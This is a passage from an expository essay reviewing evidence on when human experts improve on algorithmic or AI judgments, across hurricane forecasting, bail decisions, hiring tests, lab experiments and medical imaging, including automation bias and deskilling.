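The newest guidance comes from AI models, which learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change instead of solving the equations of physics. The US National Hurricane Center first used them in its live forecasts in 2025. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters issue an official forecast of the storm's track and strongest winds. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts for 2025 with the guidance forecasters could see before their deadline. The best of the new guidance was an ensemble from Google DeepMind. The table gives average errors, in nautical miles for the track and knots for the wind.

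| Ocean and lead time | Track: official | Track: DeepMind | Wind: official | Wind: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

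The forecasters matched or beat DeepMind on wind at all these lead times, but their track forecasts would often have been more accurate if they had copied the model's. Nobody could have known that when the season began, because the model had no record in live use, and new models usually take years to refine. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific.

By 2026 the model had a record, and the gap remained. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6, the model's track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones at five days. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the forecasters', and an automatic blend called HCCA was more accurate on wind than both.

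Forecasters give up some of this accuracy on purpose. A model's track can swing from one run to the next, and officials can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps moving, so the center changes its track gradually. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. DeepMind still had the smaller average error, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

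Forecasters who change their forecasts gradually can be slow to follow a model that is right early. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in October. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana. Two days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, but it was still west of DeepMind's, according to *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (EconoTimes, 2026). The center's forecast of the storm's strength was more accurate than DeepMind's.

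A program could also smooth out its own jumps, so steadiness is a good reason to keep a forecaster only if the forecaster can tell a real change of course from a passing one. AI models may make this harder. Two hurricane specialists told Meszaros they don't know why the DeepMind model gets a forecast right.

### Rare and severe weather

Forecasters have long argued that they matter most in unusual weather, where software has few past cases to learn from. The best recent support comes from rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 caught more of these episodes than the models did. They also had a better critical success index, which is calculated like the threat score and so penalises false alarms. DeepMind's model was in use for only the last of those three seasons, so the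 result mostly shows that forecasters could beat older guidance. Forecasters also had some bad misses, such as underestimating how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico in 2025.

Forecasters don't always do better than computer models in unusual cases, where experience is supposed to help. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examines one such case, Typhoon Khanun, which changed course abruptly. At short range, forecasters at three centres had average track errors of 77 to 83 km, compared with 58 km for the AI model Pangu-Weather and 51 to 55 km for physics models. At five days, the forecasters and the AI model had about the same error. These results come from only one storm.

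AI models have weaknesses that a forecaster can learn to spot. A comparison organised by the World Meteorological Organization, *WP-MIP* (2026), found their ten-day forecasts highly accurate but unrealistically smooth. The European Centre's AI model badly underestimated the strength of hurricanes in 2025. A forecaster who knew this could have ignored its wind forecasts. But once people can describe an error that clearly, engineers can usually correct it. Local 10 reports that the European Centre introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms.

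Automatic blends are improving too. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) combined an AI ensemble with a physics-based one to forecast temperatures in the UK, and the blend did better than either at every lead time. A forecaster who could beat each ensemble on its own might still do worse than the blend.

In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what forecasters know beyond what is in the numerical data. They trained models to predict changes in a storm's winds, with and without the written discussions that the National Hurricane Center publishes with its forecasts. For storms in 2022 and 2023, adding the text to 13 numerical measurements cut the average one-day error from 9.89 to 8.90 knots, or about 10%. The text contained useful information,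 but not all of it came from the forecasters' judgement, because they had already seen other models' forecasts when they wrote and they published at least three hours after the time of the measurements.

No multiyear study seems to compare forecasters with the best AI guidance or blends in severe weather and isolate what the forecasters' changes added. *An Evaluation of Extreme Precipitation Forecasts at the Weather Prediction Center* (Stovern, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) assesses the center's forecasts of extreme rain from 2012 to 2024, but the quality of a finished forecast doesn't show how much the forecaster contributed. Daily rankings vary too much to settle the question. In the center's *Object-Oriented QPF Verification (MODE)* (2026), the human forecast came first for July 18, 2026, with two AI models near the bottom. In the center's scores for March 14, the European AI model came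 first and the human forecast twelfth.

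## Judges and managers who may overrule an algorithm

A bail judge who overrules an algorithm often never learns whether the decision was right, while a weather forecaster who rejects a computer's rain forecast soon finds out. Bail judges in the United States decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on whether the defendant would miss court or commit another crime if released. If a judge jails someone whom an algorithm rated as safe, nobody learns what that person would have done.

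*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes how a judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom 12 (15%) miss court or commit a crime. If the judge jailed the other 20 more or less at random, about 3 of them would have done the same if released, and the true risk for the whole group is 15%. If the judge jailed them because they were drunk and threatening, perhaps 10 would have, and the true risk is 22%. The court's records are identical in both cases, so no one can tell from them whether the judge departed from the score wisely.

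In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues note that the early contests between clinicians and formulas largely ignored this problem. They addressed it using 554,689 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. When an algorithm would jail someone the judge released, the effect of jail is easy to work out, because a person in jail can't skip court. It is harder to evaluate the algorithm when it would release someone the judge jailed, because researchers have to estimate what that person would have done if released.

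The researchers could do this because New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter one with similar defendants releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and jails the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If fewer people miss court among the remaining 80 than among the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about whom to jail.

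The algorithm beat the judges by a wide margin. In a simulation, it could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% without more crime. Crime here mainly means missed court dates, because New York asks judges to consider only the risk of flight. The judges already had some statistical help, a recommendation based on a six-item checklist. But the simulation only compared the algorithm's decisions with the judges', so it doesn't show what judges do with a good algorithm's advice.

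### Overriding a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

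A judge might override the score because they are stricter or more lenient in general, or because they disagree about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of override tests whether the judge can spot the algorithm's errors. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 85% with the lowest scores.

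That policy would release some people whom the judge had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate its results. The city assigned judges almost at random, and among defendants below any given score, some judges released nearly everyone, so their results approximate how the whole group would have behaved if released. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests among those released) against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and read off its value at a 100% release rate.

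About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a large margin of error. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, but total misconduct would have risen from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants because more people would have been out.

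The other 10% or so of judges beat the algorithm. This seems to reflect skill, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise). But the 10% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 6 percentage points.

The share of judges who do better than the algorithm also shrinks when the algorithm improves. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model whose misconduct rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower, the estimated share fell from 10% to 5%. Both estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of the drop, but the arithmetic of overriding does predict a drop.

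### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to identify the best judges individually, so the researchers separated those who were very likely doing worse than the algorithm from the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but no other background made a clear difference, including years of experience, a law degree or a past as a prosecutor.

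The researchers then in effect repeated Goldberg's experiment on clinical psychologists, this time with judges. They built models that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm used, and checked how the models would have done in the judges' place. The weaker judges did worse than the model of themselves, as Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges did better than theirs. The better judges must have been using helpful information outside the algorithm's data, which makes them a rare documented case of experts whose private information improves on a formula.

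It is less clear what that information was. The judges' reports contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, details of the charge and warnings from court staff. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, though these facts predicted little. They were also more lenient towards defendants with staff warnings, which predicted misconduct. Yet adding these facts to the model of the better judges improved it only slightly. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

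The better judges were also more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. Those conditions may also explain some of the better judges' success. A judge who sends a defendant to treatment may prevent misconduct that the algorithm predicted correctly, which is valuable but isn't the same as spotting an error in its prediction.

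Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After a shift that included a defendant who had been out on release and now faced a charge such as homicide or rape, weaker judges lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges barely changed theirs. Across all judges, the extra caution had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate. Usually a different judge had released the defendant, so judges rarely received even this alarming kind of feedback on their own decisions.

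Judges' incentives also affect whether they follow advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before a contested election and returned to normal soon afterward, while misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges who can point to a recommendation are less exposed to blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Override rates therefore partly reflect how much judges fear being blamed.

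### Managers and a hiring test

Employers face the same gap with the applicants they reject. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The work resembled data entry or call handling, and the typical worker left within 99 days. The test was an online questionnaire that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

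The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers went against it by calculating an exception rate. They counted every pair in which a manager hired someone with a worse colour and left someone with a better colour unhired, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose four greens and four yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each passes over three greens for one yellow, which makes three pairs. Hiring two yellows would make eight pairs, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

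Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with worse workers. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with jobs that lasted about 6% less time. We would expect the opposite if managers made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture.

Managers who seemed to make many exceptions may have had weaker green applicants, or greens who turned down offers, which the data didn't record. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired a month or more later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate was too noisy to be sure of. The comparison leaves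 out everyone who was never hired, so it reduces the selective-labels problem but doesn't remove it.

These managers had little chance to learn from their exceptions, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired and rarely saw how those hires turned out. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and a manager's impression of an applicant could well be more useful where the work is complex or depends on teamwork.

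### What the target leaves out

An obvious objection to all these results is that the algorithm is scored only on what it was built to predict, while a judge or manager may care about other things. A manager might happily hire someone who will leave the job early but work fast. Kleinberg and colleagues consider the objection decisive in criminal sentencing. Judges weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending, so better predictions of reoffending don't establish that an algorithm would pass better sentences.

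Angelova and colleagues chose bail because the law makes the judge's aim unusually narrow. In the city they studied, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers still checked whether judges had other aims. When the researchers weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only violent offences. Racial fairness doesn't explain the judges' worse performance either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

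In the hiring study, about a quarter of the workers had records of output per hour. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, so they don't seem to have been choosing faster workers who would leave sooner.

These checks answer the objection for the aims that were measured, but some doubts remain about the measures. A new arrest is not the same as a new crime, and a missed court date counts the same whether the defendant fled or forgot. Comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate also leaves out how many people to release, which may matter more. That decision requires weighing the harm from misconduct against the earnings and government benefits that detained defendants lose, and skill at ranking defendants doesn't settle how to do that. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the algorithm at existing release rates would save about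 $2.8 million a year in harm from misconduct. Releasing everyone would recover about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits, though that figure doesn't subtract the harm from additional misconduct.

### The evidence from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), the review of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, covered a wider range of settings than courts and firms, with tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested much older systems than those of 2026.

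The review measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

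Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the pattern. They used the same design and equally accurate AIs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with the AI raised accuracy on the bird images from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred images, or 63%. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people would stop being useful as checkers at about the time the machine overtakes them. But these results compare different tasks, not the same people on the same task as the AI improves. The bail study also shows that a few people can beat an algorithm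 that is better than most of their colleagues.

The experiments also gave people little chance to become good at checking an algorithm's output. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines all 74 papers behind the review. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were not told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants feedback on outcomes.

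When people received feedback, they and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback they did somewhat worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, with an uncertain gain when there was feedback (g = 0.30) and a clear loss when there was none (g = −0.31). Perhaps explanations help only once people have learned which ones tend to accompany wrong answers.

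This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the studies compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. In three studies with case-by-case data, people did learn to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided the task contained useful signals. That makes the pair more accurate, but learning to defer can at best make people as accurate as the AI, and they have to learn where it fails to do better than that.

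Newer trials have had mixed results. In the 2026 trials described at the start, people with AI advice did worse than the AI on used-car prices but generally better on default judgments.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

Some of these losses come from human failings such as tiredness, prejudice and overconfidence. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved that part of the problem would remain even without these failings. They imagine a person and a machine that each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each is calibrated, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in exactly 80% of the cases given an estimate of 80%. A fixed rule then turns the two estimates into one answer, perhaps by averaging them or following the more confident one.

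The theorem requires very little of a rule, only that it never do worse than the less accurate of the two parties, whatever the cases are like. Apart from an exception for complete certainty, only rules that always follow the same party meet this requirement. The invented example below, with 100 cases, shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Person's estimate | Machine's estimate | Cases | Truth | Right if the more confident one decides |
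|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | yes in all 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | no in all 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | no in all 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | yes in 20 | 20 |

The person and the machine are both perfectly calibrated, and each alone gets 70 cases right. Following the more confident one gets only 60 right, and so does averaging the two. This happens because the person's stated confidence of 80% is accurate across all the cases where they give it, but badly wrong in the ten where the machine disagrees.

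Answering "no" whenever the two disagree would get 80 right here. But the same estimates could also come from a set of cases where the correct answer is "yes" whenever they disagree (with 30 yeses in the top row and 10 in the bottom one). Both parties would still be calibrated and still get 70 right, but this rule would get 60. The estimates don't show which set of cases one is in.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, not how often combinations fail. It assumes that the rule uses only the two probabilities, whereas a real checker can also look at the case itself or at the machine's reasons. It also assumes that nobody has records of how the person and the machine have done together. With such records, people can learn who tends to be right in which kind of disagreement, and Peng and colleagues point to methods that do this. Rules such as majority voting can also work when the parties'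 errors are independent, but we can't assume independence when a person and a machine work from much the same facts.

The exception for certainty covers a person or algorithm that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% and, being calibrated, is never wrong when it does. One party can then make all the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes, as automated line-calling does in tennis. In a broken-leg exception, the human is the one who steps in. Being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee, because the other party may know better in those cases. Feeling certain isn't enough either, unless the person has always been right when they felt certain.

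Records of past disagreements are therefore the more practical way to learn when to override an algorithm. A weather service can compile these records from its archives, but a bail court can compile only some of them. When a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, no one finds out how that person would have behaved if released.

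## Doctors who read images with AI

Like bail judges, radiologists never learn about some of their mistakes, because a patient whose scan they report as clear rarely gets the further tests that would reveal an error. But researchers can show the same image to many doctors, with and without a machine's answer, which makes medicine a good place to study how people check machines. The research deals with two dangers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people no longer practice because a machine does the work.

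### A better machine without better diagnoses

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's history and laboratory results, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The AI therefore got no credit for anything it detected that the panel missed.

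The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical model that combined its estimates with a radiologist's own was more accurate than 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Giving them the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

When radiologists could see the AI's output, their estimates moved about 18% closer to it. They became more accurate when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely and less accurate when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. The AI also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure on their own and less accurate if they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

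To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In a simplified form, their model is

log(odds after seeing the AI) = log(odds before) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the condition than if not, given what the radiologist already knows. Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives this evidence a weight, b, of 1. The radiologists gave it less, which was too little, and the researchers call this automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

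Treating the radiologist's and the AI's judgments as independent can do harm. Suppose a fifth of patients have some condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, considers it harmless and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI, relying only on the same shadow, puts it at 50%. For a patient about whom nothing else was known, the AI's estimate would raise the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4. A radiologist who applies that full factor moves from 10% to 31%. One who gives the AI half that weight, a factor of 2, moves to 18%. Both should have stayed at 10%, because the AI reacted only to a shadow the radiologist had already considered.

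If radiologists only gave the AI's prediction too little weight, it would still help them, because they would move toward the right answer and stop short. But if they also count the same evidence twice, they can overshoot it. This is the same problem as Goldman's guru and disciple, since the AI and the radiologist both draw on the same image.

Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the same data, neither radiologists' backgrounds nor their unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from the AI. The causes may differ between jobs. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described a similar experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure, mainly because they were too confident in their own information.

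### Following wrong advice

Other experiments have tested what doctors do when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

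The table shows the share of mammograms that readers classified correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The last column averages the two results, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
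| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

A reader who copied every suggestion from the fake AI would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced readers did as well as that. Experience barely changed readers' accuracy when the advice was right, but more than doubled it when the advice was wrong. This result is more hopeful than that of the old contests with formulas, where experience hardly mattered.

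The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. A system that is wrong 30% of the time is far worse than those in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway.

In a later eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, readers working alone caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39% when they had its prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the prompts. The study was small and included an unusual number of AI errors, but those errors are the cases in which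 a human check matters most.

Doctors may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from people as from AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Radiologists gave the AI too little weight in one experiment and made errors by following it in others. Both can happen if people have trouble telling good advice from bad and so rely on the machine a moderate amount either way. The experiments also differed in ways that would matter. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities from an AI that was better than most of them, while Dratsch's saw a single category from a source that had just been right ten times in a row.

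In screening programmes, doctors with AI can still do better than doctors without it. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so the radiologists using it don't seem to have missed more tumours. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed by correcting the AI.

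Doctors may also change how they use AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected about half and others almost none. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

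The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Override rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but many things affect mortality, so a small rise in missed or falsely reported clots might not change it noticeably.

### The ironies of automation

The worry that a supervisor loses the ability to supervise is much older than medical AI. Snellman raised it about weather forecasters in 1977. The best-known statement of it is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft.

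Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has happened. But manual skills decline without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore have lost the skills needed to take over.

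Watching is also hard to do well. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge saw a further difficulty when a computer is put in charge of decisions because it makes them better than people do. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what grounds the operator would have for rejecting one.

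Bainbridge also warned that early results could mislead, because the first people to supervise an automated plant built their skills by running it by hand, and their successors won't have had that chance. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

To test for deskilling, researchers have to measure how doctors perform without the AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools draw a box around suspicious tissue on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

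Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool arrived, to let doctors get used to it. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

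The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. The doctors found 8 cancers, up from 6, though these numbers are too small to mean much.

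With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, not significantly different from the rate before the tool arrived. Someone who looked only at the period after it arrived would have credited the AI with raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefits in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it.

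AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Doctors with more patients may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered this a serious gap and noted that the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustments. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

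Some differences between the periods count against the critics. The later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate, though it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why some centres' rates fell more than others', but it would explain the overall fall only if the first three months had been unusually good for the four centres together.

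In their reply to published letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had meant it to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials.

Two other studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years with AI in half of its rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had started with high detection rates appeared to improve. The study closely resembles the Polish one because doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. But over three years, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

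*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Norway. Yuichi Mori was also on the Polish team. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

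Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last rates. The six experienced doctors' rates changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Their odds of finding a polyp after losing the AI were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A small decline is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely.

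The results may not conflict, because the Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a whole phase and had time to readjust, while the Polish doctors switched back and forth. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. I would be surprised if doctors with decades of practice lost much skill in three months, and a change in attention fits the timing better.

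 Budzyń and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when they used AI, which also points towards attention.

These studies measure how well doctors find growths by themselves, but a doctor who checks AI's work also has to notice what it fails to mark. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a worrying difference between two groups of equal size in the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that AI's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. On that view, the two groups of patients probably differed to begin with.

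For most patients, the AI's help may outweigh any loss of vigilance. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. According to an accompanying editorial, the AI could hide trainees' lack of skill until they had to work without it. Bainbridge had the same concern about later generations of operators.

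### Remedies

One popular remedy for automation bias is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, and they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

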